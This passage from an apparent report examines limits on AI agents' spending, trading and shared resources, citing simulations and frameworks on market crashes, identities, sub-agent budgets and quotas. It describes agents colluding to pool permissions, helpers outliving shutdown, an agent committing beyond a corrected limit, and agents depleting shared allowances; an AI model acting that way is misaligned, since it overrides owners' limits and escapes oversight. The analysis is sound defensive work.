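Shared errors also make it less useful to have several models approve each large payment, a safeguard that an owner might add to a cap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

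### When agreement becomes dangerous

Similar decisions by many agents can help a market as well as harm it. Ross and colleagues simulated a market and replaced random traders with language-model agents. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them kept prices closer to fundamental value. The researchers then showed every agent the same comments, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. A cap on the agents' combined orders might have reduced these errors, but it would also have slowed the useful corrections in the first test.

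Identical limits can make agents behave alike. In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, all the agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar moments and then responded similarly, whichever model they ran. The researchers identify this as the main source of the behaviour the models shared. A platform could reduce the effect by giving agents different limits, although this won't help if they all react to the same news. When Wang and Saxena varied the size of agents' holdings in their simulated market, a fake headline still caused a crash in every run with 200 or 400 agents.

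Wang and Saxena's results also show that limits on each agent can fail to prevent a crash. With only the hard limits in force, 6% of the headline runs with 400 agents still crashed, because agents sold before any of them had lost enough to trigger the loss limit. Wang and Saxena also tested the trading pause that American exchanges apply to single stocks. It never started in 300 headline runs, because the five-minute average used to set its price band fell along with the price.

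Spreading the agents' decisions out over time reduced crashes more than mixing models did. With 200 agents, a mixture of three models crashed the market in 92% of runs, the same share as DeepSeek alone. When each of 400 DeepSeek agents decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, the share of runs with a crash fell from 100% to 13%. With 600 agents, it rose back to 97%. The number of agents needed for a crash grows with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Robinhood reported about 100 times that many agent accounts in September 2026.

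These results suggest limiting the total amount that agents on a platform can sell per minute, although nobody appears to have tested such a rule. It could make agents race to sell before others use up the allowance, similar to the magnet effect of trading halts, in which traders rush to trade before a halt begins.

### Which agents to count together

A group limit requires a definition of the group. An owner who wants to risk no more than $2,000 can fund every agent from one account that holds $2,000. The account's balance limits the total, so the owner doesn't need an identity system.

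A platform or regulator has a harder task, because some owners would split their holdings among several agents to avoid the limit. US futures regulators add an owner's holdings together, but this would not restrain the 10,000 agents in the example if each had a different owner. To limit those agents, a platform would have to cap the total holdings of everyone in the market, or of all agents that behave alike.

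Adding up what one owner's agents spend and hold requires a reliable link between each agent and its owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends giving every running copy of an agent a lasting identity linked to a named owner. A model's name isn't enough because thousands of copies share it, and neither is a shared login, because the records then don't show whose agent spent the money.

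When agents from different companies trade, each company must also be able to check who owns the other agent. Reid and colleagues recommend a common identity system for this. But on the open internet, no authority can require agents to register, and one party may use many identities. A group limit is therefore easier to enforce at a broker that already checks its customers' identities than among anonymous wallets.

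Somebody must also be able to see the total across accounts. If three brokers each cap an owner's agents at $2,000, the owner can still trade with $6,000, and no single broker's records show it. An exchange sees orders from many brokers but may not know which models placed them, and a model's developer may not see the trades that result from requests to the model. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations share data so that someone can monitor all their agents together. Ross and colleagues suggest disclosing which model an agent runs, as do Begin and colleagues. That would help a regulator find agents running the same model, but different models can also behave alike, so a regulator would need to compare the agents' decisions as well.

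### Budgets for sub-agents

An agent can also create sub-agents to do parts of its task. Suppose an agent with a $500 budget creates four sub-agents, and each of them creates four more. If the software gives every agent its own $500 cap, the 21 agents can spend a total of $10,500.

Taking each helper's budget out of its creator's prevents this. The agent could keep $100 of its $500 and give $100 to each of its four helpers, and each helper could then keep $20 and give $20 to each of its own four. The total stays at $500 however many levels there are. When a helper finishes, its unused money returns to its creator. As with simultaneous payments, the software must deduct the money from the creator's budget in the same step that adds it to the helper's.

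Reid and colleagues warn that helpers may keep running after someone stops the agent that created them. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down to every helper, giving each one an expiry time, and capping how many can run at once. Funding each helper from its creator's budget adds another safeguard, because a forgotten helper can spend only what it has already received.

A limit can also change while agents are working. In an example from the framework, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000. Software should check the limit again just before each commitment, and any reduction must also reach helpers that have already received money.

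### Tying budgets to tests

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes basing each agent's budget on how reliably it behaves under pressure rather than on how capable it is. Three tests measure whether the agent follows constraints, resists made-up information and responds properly to ethical challenges. The agent's lowest result determines its tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling.

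An agent's certified scores also decay over time. Suppose a tier requires at least 0.60 on every test, and an agent's lowest score is 0.65. If scores decay by 1% a day, the agent falls below 0.60 after about eight days and must pass the tests again or move to a lower tier. It can drop a tier sooner as a result of a random check.

Agents may create helpers only from the fourth of five levels upward. An agent can delegate a task only under these conditions:

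- The agent's own tier is high enough for the task.
- The agent that receives the task has separately qualified for the tier that the task requires.
- The delegating agent is liable if the other agent breaks the task's constraints.
- The system records the delegation in the delegating agent's audit trail.

If a task passes through several agents, the lowest tier among them determines what they may do. Baxi derives from this that agents with different weaknesses cannot collude to reach a higher tier than that of their weakest member, however they divide the work. Collusion here means pooling permissions rather than fixing prices.

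The proof assumes that agents in a group cooperate only through delegation chains, and that the chain includes every member. In practice, a group could leave its weakest member out of the chain, so the rule limits each chain rather than the whole group. The rule also depends on the tests measuring reliability correctly, and on all paid work taking place under contracts that software can check. Agents could still cooperate without delegating anything, for example by matching one another's prices. Baxi leaves coordinated bidding as an open problem.

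The proposal also lacks two things that a group budget needs. A delegating agent is liable for its helper's violations, but the helper's budget does not count against the delegating agent's budget. The registration record contains an identifier, a fingerprint of the model, information about its training, its test results and a date, but it does not name an owner, so one owner could register ten agents and get ten budgets.

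Baxi also claims to prove that the economy's overall safety never falls as it grows, but safety is measured as a weighted average, which a less reliable newcomer can lower. If an agent with $100 at stake and a reliability score of 0.6 joins one with the same stake and a score of 0.9, overall safety drops from 0.9 to 0.75. Baxi has run the underlying tests on existing models, but hasn't tested the economy itself, even in a simulation.

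### Quotas on shared resources

Agents can also harm one another without trading, by using up a shared resource. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents with a fixed daily allowance for an online service. No agent has a reason to save any of it for the others, so the allowance runs out early and even the agents that used little must stop. Reid and colleagues also cite simulations of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution in which language models given neutral instructions usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

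A modest cap on each agent may not stop some agents from using up a shared budget. Suppose 20 agents share 1,000 model calls a day and each can use at most 100. If a fault makes every agent retry its work, ten of them can use all 1,000 calls and leave the other ten with none. The table compares this rule with two others, on a day when five agents need 100 calls each and the rest need 20 each, and on a day when all 20 need 100 each.

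| Rule | Five agents need 100, the rest 20 | All 20 agents need 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 each | All get what they need | Some may get nothing |
| At most 50 each | Five agents get half of what they need, and 450 calls go unused | Each gets 50 |
| 30 reserved for each, 400 shared | All get what they need | Each gets at least 30 |

A cap of 50 ensures the calls won't run out, but leaves almost half of them unused on the uneven day. Reserving some calls for each agent and sharing the rest avoids both problems here, though an operator would need to know roughly how many calls the agents normally use.

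Reid and colleagues recommend that whoever runs the shared system enforce limits through quotas, rationing or prices, because agents that hold back voluntarily lose out to those that don't. The system could also slow all agents down automatically as total use approaches the limit. They suggest keeping the exact trigger secret so that agents can't exploit it. They present these measures as options and don't test them.

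If the price rises as the allowance shrinks, agents with less urgent work have a reason to wait. But an owner with a large budget can outbid the others even for unimportant tasks. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests allocation caps or priority queues if agents with wealthy users monopolise scarce resources such as appointment slots.

Per-agent quotas also give owners a reason to run more agents. In the example, a department that runs ten of the 20 agents gets half of the reserved calls. If the operator reserved calls for each department instead, a department could not increase its share by creating another agent.
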